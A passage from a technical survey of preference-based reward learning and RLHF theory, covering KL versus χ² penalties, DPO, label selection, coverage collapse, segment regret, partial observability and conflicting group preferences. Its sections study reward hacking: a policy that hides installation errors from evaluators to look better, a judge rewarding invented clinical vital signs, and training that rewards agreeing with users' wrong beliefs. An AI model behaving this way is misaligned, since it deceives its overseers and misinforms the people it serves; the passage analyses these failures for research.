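Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso raise a related objection in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), that a KL penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors in the learned reward r̂. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that under the reference policy r̂ exceeds t with probability t^(−3), and that these high scores are errors. Suppose also that a new policy follows the reference, except that with probability q it picks a response scoring above t. This raises the expected learned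 reward by roughly qt or more, while the KL divergence is at most 3q log t. With t = 1,000,000 and q = 0.001, the expected learned reward rises by about 1,000 and the divergence is at most 0.04. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, its expected value changes by at most 0.001. By making t larger and q smaller, we can make the expected learned reward as high as we like and the divergence as small as we like, while the expected true reward barely changes.

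The maximum of the penalised objective for one prompt is β log E_ref[exp(r̂/β)], where E_ref is the average over the reference policy. This is infinite for every β if r̂ has a heavy upper tail, but finite for every β if r̂ is normally distributed. Suppose also that the error e is independent of r* under the reference policy. Then exp(r̂/β) is the product of exp(r*/β) and exp(e/β), and the second factor is independent of the true reward. The trained policy therefore has the same expected true reward as one trained on r* with the same β.

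The objection therefore holds only if r̂ has no upper limit, its errors are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, and training finds the extreme responses. Clipping r̂ to a fixed range removes the first condition. Independence is also a strong assumption. In the three-response example, the one large error falls on the worst response, so the policy fails at β = 0.1 even though r̂ is bounded.

### A χ² penalty

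Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the average logarithm with the average ratio itself. If the responses in the preference data come from π_ref, we can write the coverage coefficient as

c(π) = E_π[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ],

which equals one plus twice the χ² divergence as they define it. Penalising this divergence thus penalises exactly the quantity in the error bound.

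Suppose π̂ maximises Ĵ(π) − βc(π). The regret then satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε√c(π*) + βc(π*) + [ ε√c(π̂) − βc(π̂) ].

The bracket contains both the possible overrating of π̂ and the penalty that π̂ had to pay. As c(π̂) grows, the penalty grows faster than the possible error, so the bracket never exceeds ε²/(4β), whatever π̂ is. If we choose β = ε/(2√c(π*)), the whole bound becomes

Regret(π̂) ≤ 2ε√c(π*).

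As with pessimistic maximum likelihood, the bound no longer depends on the coverage of π̂. The same argument fails for a KL penalty, because KL may grow only logarithmically in c(π̂), which is too slow to offset ε√c(π̂).

The best policy under this penalty also has a different shape. It multiplies each reference probability by (r̂ − τ)/(2β), or by zero if this is negative, where τ makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio to the reference therefore grows linearly with r̂ instead of exponentially. For the same three responses we get:

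| β | Probability of C | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.3% | 1.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 1.99 |
| 0.01 | 5.2% | 1.90 |

β multiplies a different quantity in each table, so we shouldn't compare the tables row by row. But no β gives the KL policy more than about 1.88, whereas the χ² policy stays at or above 1.90 from β = 0.2 down to 0.01. The χ² policy also fails if the penalty is weak enough, always answering C below β = 0.0005.

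A χ² penalty also prevents the problem in the heavy-tailed example. The policy that with probability 0.001 picks a response scoring above a million has a KL divergence of at most 0.04, but its coverage coefficient is about 10¹². The χ² penalty limits the gain in learned reward whenever r̂ has finite variance under the reference policy.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses and n comparisons. Half the time, the reference policy gives a safe response worth ½. It gives each of two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, with probability 1/(2n), and otherwise gives a worthless response. With a probability that doesn't shrink as n grows, no comparison includes either rare response, so the fitted reward may swap their values. When that happens and β is at most 1/(2 log n), the KL policy gives the wrong rare response so often that its expected reward stays well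 below the safe response's, however large n is. The χ² policy with β proportional to 1/√n falls short of the safe response's reward by only about 1/√n.

This example alone doesn't rule out a well-chosen KL penalty. If β = 1/log n, direct calculation shows that the KL policy's regret is also only about 1/√n. The common worthless response is ½ worse than the safe one, so the policy can avoid it even under a fairly strong penalty. If two equally common responses differ by about 1.3β instead, the KL policy loses about 0.28β by choosing the worse one too often. When the gap is unknown, β should therefore be small, but it can't go much below 1/(2 log n) because of the rare response. The worst-case regret then falls only in proportion to 1/log n, so halving it requires squaring the number of comparisons. Huang and colleagues extend their lower bound to every β with a more elaborate construction.

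The best β for the χ² guarantee depends on c(π*), which we don't know, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose β from the data. If we set β without knowing c(π*), the bound grows in proportion to c(π*) instead of to its square root.

### Fitting the policy directly to comparisons

DPO starts from the KL solution and solves it for the reward:

r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

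The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry loss. We can then fit π directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. This is equivalent to fitting r̂ first and then training a policy on it with a KL penalty if the fit is exact for every response. With partial coverage, the two methods can behave quite differently.

Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often and never gives C, so the data contain only comparisons of A with B. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the ratio π(A)/π(B) is e. A policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 73%, 27% and 0% has this ratio, and so does one with 0.73%, 0.27% and 99%. Both fit the data equally well, but the first has an expected true reward of 1.73 and the second 0.02. IPO has the same weakness, because its squared loss also depends only on the ratio between the probabilities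 of A and B.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail even if we rule out such free constants. They assume that the reward implied by π has a mean squared error of at most ε on the reference policy's own responses. Their example has three responses, and the reference policy gives only the first two. The implied rewards of those two are both too low by √ε, so π gives each of them e^(−√ε/β) times its correct probability and gives the third response the rest. If √ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third response gets 9.5%. Since the reference policy never gives that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised objective is minus infinity.

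DPO's loss is derived from a KL-penalized objective but has no separate KL term. It depends only on the probabilities π gives to responses in the data, so it doesn't measure how π spreads probability over other responses. Online RLHF, as Song and colleagues use the term, samples new responses from the current policy during training, scores them with r̂ and computes the KL penalty on them. People don't have to compare these responses. If the reference policy gives C zero probability, the KL solution does too.

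Song and colleagues show that global coverage is necessary and sufficient for DPO. Global coverage means that no policy can give any response more than a fixed multiple of its reference probability. Online RLHF needs this limit only for policies within a KL distance of 2R′/β from the reference, where R′ is the largest absolute value of r̂. The theorem for online RLHF requires r̂ to be bounded and accurate on the reference policy's responses. If r̂ is unbounded, the same three-response construction makes online RLHF fail too.

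The two conditions differ most clearly for responses that the reference policy can never give. Language models normally give every text some positive probability, so global coverage holds with some finite multiple, but that multiple is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁶⁹ responses of 100 tokens, and a policy could always give the least likely one, so the multiple must exceed 10⁴⁶⁹. The weaker condition can still include policies far from the reference policy. If R′ = 3 and β = 0.1, the KL distance may be as large as 60, which allows a policy that always gives a single response with a reference probability of about 10⁻²⁶.

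Sharing parameters changes what counts as coverage, as it did for reward models. In one simulation by Song and colleagues, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the comparisons covered only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and online training correctly raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, and lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data. In another simulation, 500 responses shared no features, and DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered half without any information about their quality. A fall in the probability of both compared responses, often observed with DPO, can therefore be a sign either that the policy is generalising correctly or that it is drifting away from the data.

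Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which tries to repair DPO by adding a KL penalty computed on fresh responses from the policy. In three runs of a summarization test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the average win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and the average KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. HyPO still had a lower win rate than full online training, and on a larger chat model it took 18 hours to train, compared with 3 for DPO.

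Huang and colleagues change the DPO loss instead. Their method, χPO, replaces log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio π/π_ref, and clips large differences. The new term corresponds to the χ² penalty. The logarithm remains because a pure χ² penalty can set probabilities to zero, and then we can't recover the reward from the policy. With a suitable β, the regret against any policy π* is at most about

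V e^(2R) √( c(π*) log(M/δ)/n ),

for M candidate policies and n comparisons, where true rewards lie between 0 and R, and V limits the differences between implied rewards. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry choices, responses drawn from π_ref, and a class of policies that contains the best one under the combined penalty. The factor e^(2R) comes from near-certain choices, and keeping the policy close to the data doesn't remove it. Huang and colleagues tested χPO against DPO on a summarization task. They also prove that a popular alternative, which adds a supervised term to DPO, lacks this kind of guarantee unless the class of policies is convex, a condition that language models don't satisfy.

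### Choosing what to label

We can also bring the data closer to the policy. Zhu and colleagues suggest using their error bound to choose the next pair to compare, which would be the pair whose feature difference the earlier comparisons cover worst. This improves the reward estimate in every direction, including directions that no trained policy would take.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the outputs that training might lead to. Developers start with a cheap judge, such as a language model that scores outputs, and can afford a few expert labels, given as scores rather than comparisons. Experts score n outputs drawn from a distribution ρ. The developers use these scores to correct the judge, then train the policy on the corrected reward r̂ with a KL penalty.

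If we subtract the KL penalty from the value of each policy, the regret equals β KL(π̂‖π_β*), where π_β* is the policy we would get by training on r* with the same penalty. From this it follows that

Regret ≤ (K/(2β)) × Var_ρ(r̂ − r*).

K is the largest ratio of any output's probability under a trained policy to its probability under ρ. The trained policies are those for r̂, r*, and every weighted average of the two.

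We want a ρ that keeps K small whatever the true reward is. Let m(y) be the highest probability that any plausible trained policy gives output y, and let S be the sum of m(y) over all outputs. Any ρ must give each y a probability of at least m(y)/K, and since the probabilities under ρ sum to one, K is at least S. Choosing ρ proportional to m achieves K = S. Dandapanthula and colleagues call this distribution the envelope.

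In the three-response example with β = 0.1, a policy trained on the rewards 2, 1, 3 gives C 98% of the time, and one trained on the true reward almost always gives A. If the plausible reward functions are these two and their averages, the envelope gives A and C about half the labels each. Ten labels then have a 99.9% chance of including C, compared with 1% if we draw them from the reference policy.

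In practice we don't know the true reward, so Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that both it and the corrected reward lie within a given distance of the judge, though they acknowledge that one typically can't verify this. Under this assumption, the envelope depends only on the output probabilities of a policy trained on the uncorrected judge, with extra weight on its less likely outputs. The theory also assumes that training reaches the exact KL solution.

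They prove that sampling from the envelope takes far fewer labels than sampling from the base model in a simplified problem where the judge overrates m bad outputs that together make up a share s of the base model's outputs. If each label corrects only the output it belongs to, the envelope needs on the order of m log m labels, and no other distribution can do better. Sampling from the base model takes about 1/s times as many.

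Their more realistic test used a small language model to write clinical notes and another to judge how complete they were. The judge rewarded notes that invented vital signs. A stronger language model stood in for the expert and labelled eight notes, and the developers used these labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. When the eight notes came from the base model, training raised the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0%. These figures are averages over three runs, and no physicians reviewed the results.

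In a second test, a model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, so the researchers could calculate the effect of training exactly. Training on the original judge raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels from the base model, but fell to 2.1% with 256 labels from the envelope.

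### When training loses the best response

So far we have assumed that training finds the policy that maximises its objective. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard method may take extremely long to do so, even if the reward is exactly right and the starting policy is good. The paper measures coverage by dividing one by the probability that the policy gives a best response to a prompt, then averaging over prompts. A value of 6 for one prompt means that it takes six attempts on average to get a best response.

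The method is REINFORCE, which follows the gradient of the expected reward and underlies many of the algorithms used for language models. Suppose each response has an adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. REINFORCE then changes the score of response y in proportion to

π(y) × ( r(y) − J(π) ).

The score of a common response therefore rises faster than that of an equally good rare one. Suppose the best response is worth 1 and has probability 1/6, a second is worth 0.9 and has probability 1/2, and a thousand responses worth 0 share the remaining 1/3. The expected reward is 0.62, so the best response's score rises at a rate of 0.06 and the second's at 0.14. The average rate, weighted by probability, is 0.08. The best response's score rises more slowly than this average, so its probability falls even as the expected reward goes up.

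The authors call this coverage collapse. They prove that, for any small tolerance η, there is a problem with starting coverage of at most 6 where the coverage measure grows to e raised to a multiple of 1/√η before the policy's reward comes within η of the best and stays there. The number of training steps needed is at least proportional to that value. This happens even with exact gradients and a separate score for every response, so neither noise nor shared parameters cause it.

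A KL penalty towards the starting policy doesn't prevent the collapse. The policy can come within η of the best reward only if the penalty is weak, with its coefficient β at most of order η. A penalty this weak noticeably counters the collapse only after the best response has become extremely rare.

Huang and colleagues propose keeping the penalty strong but repeatedly resetting the reference policy to the current one, so that each round makes a small improvement. For policies that are linear in fixed features, they prove that several algorithms of this kind reach a nearly optimal policy in a number of samples and steps that depends on the starting policy's coverage. In a small simulation with exact gradients, their approach also made faster progress than REINFORCE.

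These results take the reward as given. With a learned reward, resetting the reference weakens the protection the penalty is meant to provide. If each round reaches its exact solution with strength β, the policy after k rounds is proportional to π_ref e^(k r̂/β), where π_ref is the original reference, which is the same policy that a single round with strength β/k would produce. In the three-response example, the policy produces C 0.4% of the time after one round at β = 1 and 98% of the time after ten rounds with resets, although the penalty isn't weak in any single round.

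## When people do not compare as the model assumes

Keeping the policy close to the data helps only if r̂ is accurate on the responses in the data. The guarantees so far all assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry model and compare true rewards or returns. If people compare something else, r̂ can converge to the wrong function, even with unlimited data on every pair.

Suppose the true rewards of answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but C is worded so confidently that people choose as if it were worth 3. With all three pairs equally common, the fitted reward r̂ converges to 2, 1 and 3 and predicts every choice probability exactly. Its loss is 0.510 and the true reward's loss is 1.122, so the excess preference loss of r̂ is −0.61. The policy that maximises r̂ always answers C, with a regret of 2. More comparisons wouldn't help, because people who valued C at 3 would make the same choices.

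In general, if people's choices follow the logistic curve but depend on differences in a quantity other than the reward, the fit recovers that quantity and the loss does not show the error. If no reward can produce the real probabilities, the fit can only approximate them, and the approximation depends on how often each pair occurs.

### Judging decisions

In the earlier grid, where each step has a reward of −1, suppose two clips start in the same cell and last two steps each. In one the agent walks towards the goal, and in the other it walks away. Both have a return of −2, so the usual model predicts that viewers will choose each clip half the time, though most would presumably prefer the first.

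Knox and colleagues propose that people compare segment regret instead. Let V*(s) be the best expected return achievable from state s, and Q*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The segment regret of a fragment ζ is

regret(ζ) = Σ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ],

and people prefer ζ₁ to ζ₂ with probability σ(regret(ζ₂) − regret(ζ₁)). Without randomness or discounting, the sum telescopes to V*(s₀) − G(ζ) − V*(sₙ), so the model takes into account where a fragment starts and ends as well as its return. Walking away from the goal for two steps has a segment regret of 4, because the agent has to walk those two steps back. Walking towards it has a segment regret of 0, so people prefer that clip 98.2% of the time.

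The two models also treat luck differently. A winning lottery ticket gives a high return, but segment regret counts only the decision to buy it, which was bad if the odds were poor.

Theorem 3.1 of Knox and colleagues, by which such comparisons determine the set of optimal policies, doesn't need the logistic curve. It is enough that people prefer the fragment with the lower segment regret more than half the time and split evenly on ties. The proof has three steps:

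1. The choice probabilities put all fragments of a given length in order of segment regret. No fragment can have a segment regret below 0, and those with exactly 0 are the ones in which every action is optimal. The top of the order therefore contains all the optimal fragments and no others.
2. An action is optimal in a state exactly when it occurs there in one of these top fragments. A policy is optimal exactly when it uses only such actions, so the top fragments determine the set of optimal policies.
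3. A learned reward that predicts the same choice probabilities puts the fragments in the same order. It therefore has the same top fragments and the same optimal policies as r*.

The argument works even without noise and with γ unknown. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, noiseless comparisons of returns could not reveal whether the gamble was worth taking. People who judge by segment regret prefer both outcomes of the gamble to the safe action if the gamble is worth taking, and the safe action to both outcomes if it isn't.

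The theorem assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour when they see it, which is hard in a task they don't understand well.

### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid to find out how people actually judge. A van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. It loses 1 for each step on ordinary road and 2 for each step on brick, and coins and roadblocks change its score slightly. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, explained the rewards as dollar amounts and let them practise. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

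Since they knew the true reward, they could test the two models of choice directly. They fitted a scale factor for each model and measured the loss on held-out preferences. The loss was 0.62 for return and 0.57 for segment regret, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

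The game involves no chance, so we can't learn from these data whether people overlook luck. Knox and colleagues suggest that a version of segment regret that includes luck may fit better when people judge outcomes they have seen.

The models differed less in the policies they produced. With about 180 or more preferences, both always produced a near-optimal policy, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced one more often. But the researchers had chosen some of the pairs specifically to help the return model, which without those pairs did worse than a random policy.

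Fitting the regret model is harder because segment regret depends on the best achievable return under each candidate reward, and recomputing that return at every training step would be very slow. Knox and colleagues compute in advance how a set of policies behaves, then approximate the best achievable return under each candidate by the highest return among those policies. This requires a way to predict or simulate what the policies will do.

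### An advantage function mistaken for a reward

What does the usual method learn if people really do judge by segment regret? Define the optimal advantage of an action as

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

The optimal advantage A* is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. A segment's regret is minus the sum of its advantages, so if people compare segments by regret, they prefer ζ₁ to ζ₂ with probability σ(ΣA*(ζ₁) − ΣA*(ζ₂)). This is the usual formula with A* in place of the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reward model fitted on the assumption that people compare summed reward will therefore approximate A*.

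In the earlier task, the left route returned 9 and the right route 6.5, so the advantage of going left is 0 and that of going right is −2.5. Both finishing steps have an advantage of 0, although their true rewards are 10 and 5. Anyone who reads the advantages as rewards will wrongly conclude that the two finishing steps are equally good, but a policy trained on the advantages still goes left.

In general, if A* is the reward, the best return from every state is 0, and a policy achieves it only by always acting optimally. A* is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V*, averaged over next states, so every policy keeps the same regret in that environment. The discount rate used in training doesn't change which policies are optimal, because the best action already has the highest immediate reward. The researchers who objected that people judge decisions also made this argument, which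 is the best defence of the usual model against their objection.

The defence weakens when the fit is imperfect. The maximum of a learned A* over actions may be slightly above 0 in some states and below 0 in others. Suppose there is no discounting and the agent can decide when to finish. If the learned rewards around some loop of states add up to more than 0, the policy will circle forever. If they add up to less than 0 around every loop, the policy will finish even in tasks where it ought to continue. In 1,080 runs on small grids, the sign of the largest loop total strongly predicted whether training on the learned function did better or worse than taking the action with the highest learned advantage in each state.

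That simpler rule needs no reinforcement learning, and an added constant does not affect it. Those who prefer the usual training can use the earlier remedy of including clips that run past the end of an episode, which pushes the maxima towards 0. Knox and colleagues found that this helped greatly but often left some bias towards or against finishing.

They also use the argument to explain a common practice with chat models. Developers train on one reply at a time, as if γ were 0, though a conversation has many turns. If labelers judge each reply by how well it sets up the rest of the conversation, the learned scores are advantages, and choosing the highest-scoring reply each time is correct. It is unclear whether labelers do this, since the human evidence comes from the delivery game. For single-turn tasks the two models agree, because the advantage of a response is its reward minus the best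 reward for that prompt, and this constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

An advantage function also becomes outdated when the environment changes. If someone blocks the finishing step on the left, so that the left route earns nothing, the right route becomes better by 6.5, but the learned advantages still rank the left route higher. To learn what outcomes are worth, we could ask people to compare results and ignore how good the decisions were. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either results or decisions, and that training or the interface can influence which they use.

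### Judging from a partial view

People who evaluate an agent's work may see only a log or a final answer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that an evaluator sees observations o, forms a belief about which trajectory produced them, and compares expected returns under these beliefs. If each trajectory always produces the same observations, the usual fit converges, up to a constant, to

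G_obs(ζ) = average of G(ζ′) over the trajectories ζ′ that the evaluator thinks might have produced o(ζ).

Training then maximises how good the behaviour looks.

In their main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, a set of programming tools for graphics cards. Success adds 10 and a visible failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, in which case a failure subtracts 6, because the user would rather know about the failure. After a hidden failure, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped.

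If the evaluator thinks that such a log means a hidden failure half the time, the log looks worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2. A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding errors makes failures look better. The table compares this case with one where installation rarely succeeds and the evaluator is much more suspicious.

| Chance of success | Suspicion of a hidden failure | Action | True return | Apparent return |
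|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Stop | 1 | −2 |
| 50% | 50% | Install openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50% | Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Stop | 1 | −4.4 |
| 10% | 90% | Install openly | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Install and hide errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the trained policy hides errors and has a regret of 0.5. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the policy looks better than the best policy, and evaluators overestimate it more. In the second case, stopping is best but looks suspicious, so the trained policy openly attempts an installation that will almost certainly fail, with a regret of 3.5. They call this overjustification: the policy has a lower true return than the best policy, and evaluators underestimate it less.

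By their Theorem 4.5, deceptive inflation, overjustification or both must occur whenever the trained policy is not truly optimal and the best policy does not also have the highest apparent return. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which evaluators overestimate a policy's trajectories, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. A policy's apparent return minus its true return is E⁺ − E⁻. The trained policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy and a lower true return, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means that its E⁺ is larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is smaller, which is overjustification, or both. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same comparisons.

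### When beliefs are known

We might try to correct for this by including the evaluator's beliefs in the model we fit. Comparisons then determine the average of the return G under each belief, up to a shared constant. Suppose D is the return of some reward function and averages to zero under the belief the evaluator forms from each possible observation. Then adding D to G doesn't change the comparisons. By Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues, the comparisons determine G up to a constant exactly when the only such D is zero.

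The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, we can add 100 to the reward for success with suppression and subtract 100 from the reward for success without it. No comparison changes, but the best policy under the new reward suppresses errors. The comparisons can't rule out this reward even if we know the evaluator's beliefs exactly.

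In another example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A quiet success leaves the same log as not trying. The usual training goes wrong here too. The agent learns not to try if the evaluator tends to read this log as a success, and learns to fill the log with unwanted detail if the evaluator tends to suspect it didn't try. But here, knowing the evaluator's beliefs is enough to recover the return, because comparisons with visible failures reveal what stopping after Python is worth. Suppose stopping is worth 1, the ambiguous log looks worth 5.5, and the evaluator thinks it means a quiet success with probability 0.9. Then a quiet success must be worth 6, because 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5.

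Lang and colleagues ran four small simulations of these two examples. Training that modeled the human's beliefs produced the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The usual training never produced the best policy. They also prove that, if the comparisons determine the return, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

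Obtaining the beliefs is the difficult part, because they differ between people and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what evaluators expect about the features that matter for reward. Letting evaluators see everything in a sample of cases, or question the system about what it did, would address the cause more directly.

If evaluators knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, their estimates would be right on average, and apparent and true returns would agree for every policy. In the CUDA example, an evaluator who knows that the agent always tries to install CUDA with errors suppressed will treat a silent log as a failure, so the agent gains nothing by hiding errors. Lang and colleagues regard this case as unrealistic. Evaluators may learn what a system tends to do, but they would have to keep up with a policy that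 changes throughout training.

The learning program may also see only noisy signs of a hidden state, such as what a user wants. In the method studied in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026), the program estimates the state with a learned model of how states change and what signs they produce, then fits the reward using these estimates. Part of the error in the fitted reward shrinks with more comparisons, part comes from errors in the learned model, and part comes from regularisation. More comparisons don't reduce the error from the learned model, so improving that model may help more than collecting more comparisons.

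Errors in the estimated state could also build up over time. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that after t steps the expected error is at most

c (1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α), with α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ),

provided that α is below 1. Here c depends on the errors in the learned model. κ_P measures how much the distributions of the next state overlap when the process starts from different states, and κ_Φ is the same kind of measure for the signs. If κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, then α = 0.5 and the bound never exceeds 2c.

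This condition is restrictive, because the influence of past hidden states must fade quickly. If a user has a fixed goal throughout a conversation, different goals never lead to the same next state. Then κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1, so the theorem doesn't apply, although the estimates may still be good in practice.

### One reward for several groups

Suppose that 60% of users want a friendly answer and 40% urgently need a safety warning. Response A contains the warning, B is friendlier, and C is a refusal. Within each group, comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

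| Response | Reward for the 60% | Reward for the 40% | Average reward | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 3.8 | 65% | 1.68 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2.2 | 70% | 1.81 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15% | 0 |

A has by far the highest average reward, but the reward fitted to everyone's comparisons is highest for B. If we take the average reward as the true one, the policy based on the fitted reward has a regret of 1.6. The fitted reward's loss is only about 0.00006 higher than that of a perfect predictor of the pooled choices, so we couldn't detect the problem from the loss.

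Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study such cases as hidden context, and find that the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that amounts to ranking them by average win rate. We can derive this from the loss. Let p(y, y′) be the share of people who choose y over y′, and suppose that all pairs are equally common and each response has its own reward. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each r̂(y) is zero, which gives

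Σ p(y, y′) = Σ σ( r̂(y) − r̂(y′) ),

where both sums run over the other responses y′. The fit therefore reproduces each response's average win rate exactly. Since a response with a higher fitted reward has a higher predicted win rate, the two orders must agree.

Win rates hardly reflect how strongly people feel. The 40% prefer A to B by 7 units and choose it 99.9% of the time. If they valued A at 80 instead of 8, its average reward would rise from 3.8 to 32.6, but the share of all people who choose A over B would rise only from 47.12% to 47.15%.

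A response's rank also depends on which responses it is compared with. If we replace C with a response D that is worth −5 to the 60% and 4 to the 40%, A wins 73% of its comparisons and B only 57%, because the 40% usually prefer D to B. The fit then puts A first, even though everyone values A and B the same as before.

In general, no analysis of the pooled comparisons can recover the average reward. With two groups and three responses, there are five unknowns (two reward gaps for each group and the share of labelers in one group), but the comparisons supply only three probabilities. To recover the average, we would need to know which group each labeler belongs to, or have enough comparisons from each labeler to work it out. We could then fit a separate reward for each group.

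Averaging those rewards still requires a common scale. We can't get one from comparisons, because people in one group may have a higher sensitivity β. The average is meaningful only if we assume that a unit of reward matters equally in both groups.

The simple model does better when everyone's preferences are weak. Near zero, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, σ(t) ≈ ½ + t/4, so averaging people's choice probabilities is nearly the same as averaging their reward gaps. If all the rewards in the table were a tenth as large, people would choose A over B 53.7% of the time, and the fitted model would correctly rank A first.

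### Disagreements that no reward can fit

Sometimes the pooled comparisons don't form a consistent order. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and nearly always choose accordingly. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory. Differences in reward must sum to zero around the cycle, but the log odds sum to 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08, so no reward can match them. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and has a loss of 0.693, while predicting the true choice probabilities would give a loss of 0.637.

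Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, examine how such cycles interact with the features a reward model uses. They prove that a reward's loss exceeds the perfect predictor's by exactly the sum of two terms, the embedding loss and the agreement cost. The embedding loss arises when responses have the same features but people treat them differently. The agreement cost is the divergence between the choice probabilities, averaged over responses with the same features, and the reward's predictions.

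In the cycle, suppose the model has a single feature, with the same value for A and C. The choice probabilities are then all ½ when averaged over responses with the same features, so the whole shortfall of 0.057 is embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three responses, the whole shortfall is agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds for two terms, the embedding loss and the agreement cost, that move in opposite directions as the features become finer. In their experiments on synthetic data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added features. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, which they take as evidence that richer representations can make the fit worse.

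That conclusion needs a qualification, because finer features that include the coarser ones can't raise the lowest achievable loss on the whole population. Any reward built on the coarser features can also be built on the finer ones. In the cycle, the total is 0.057 with either set. A higher total must come from something else, such as an imperfect fit. The split is still useful for deciding what to do next, because better features can reduce embedding loss but can't make a cycle consistent. That would take separate rewards for different groups, or a decision procedure that doesn't rely on a single reward.

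A defender of a single reward could argue that it should follow the majority, not the average strength of feeling. In the example with the safety warning and the refusal, B beats both A and C by majority, and the fit ranks B first. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that the fit follows majority preferences if only one evaluator labels each pair, but it may not do so when each pair has many labels. When D replaces C, B still beats both alternatives by majority, but the fit ranks A first.

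## What experiments measure

To test whether a reward model that fits comparisons well also produces a good policy, we need to know the true reward. Nobody knows it when the judges are human, so most experimenters generate the comparisons from a known reward, either a formula in a simulated task or a larger reward model.

### Accurate rewards and failing robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth with a spoon, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers recorded 324 trajectories of a good policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, then compared every pair by true return, giving 52,326 error-free comparisons. Their reward model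 was a small neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. They measured its accuracy on 1,770 pairs from 60 further trajectories, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | True return, trained on learned reward | True return, trained on true reward | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% and 83% |
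| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% and 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% and 97% |

In all three tasks, the bad policy had a higher return under the learned reward than the good one, so policy training did not cause the failure. In Reacher, the returns were 45.0 for the bad policy and 3.4 for the good one.

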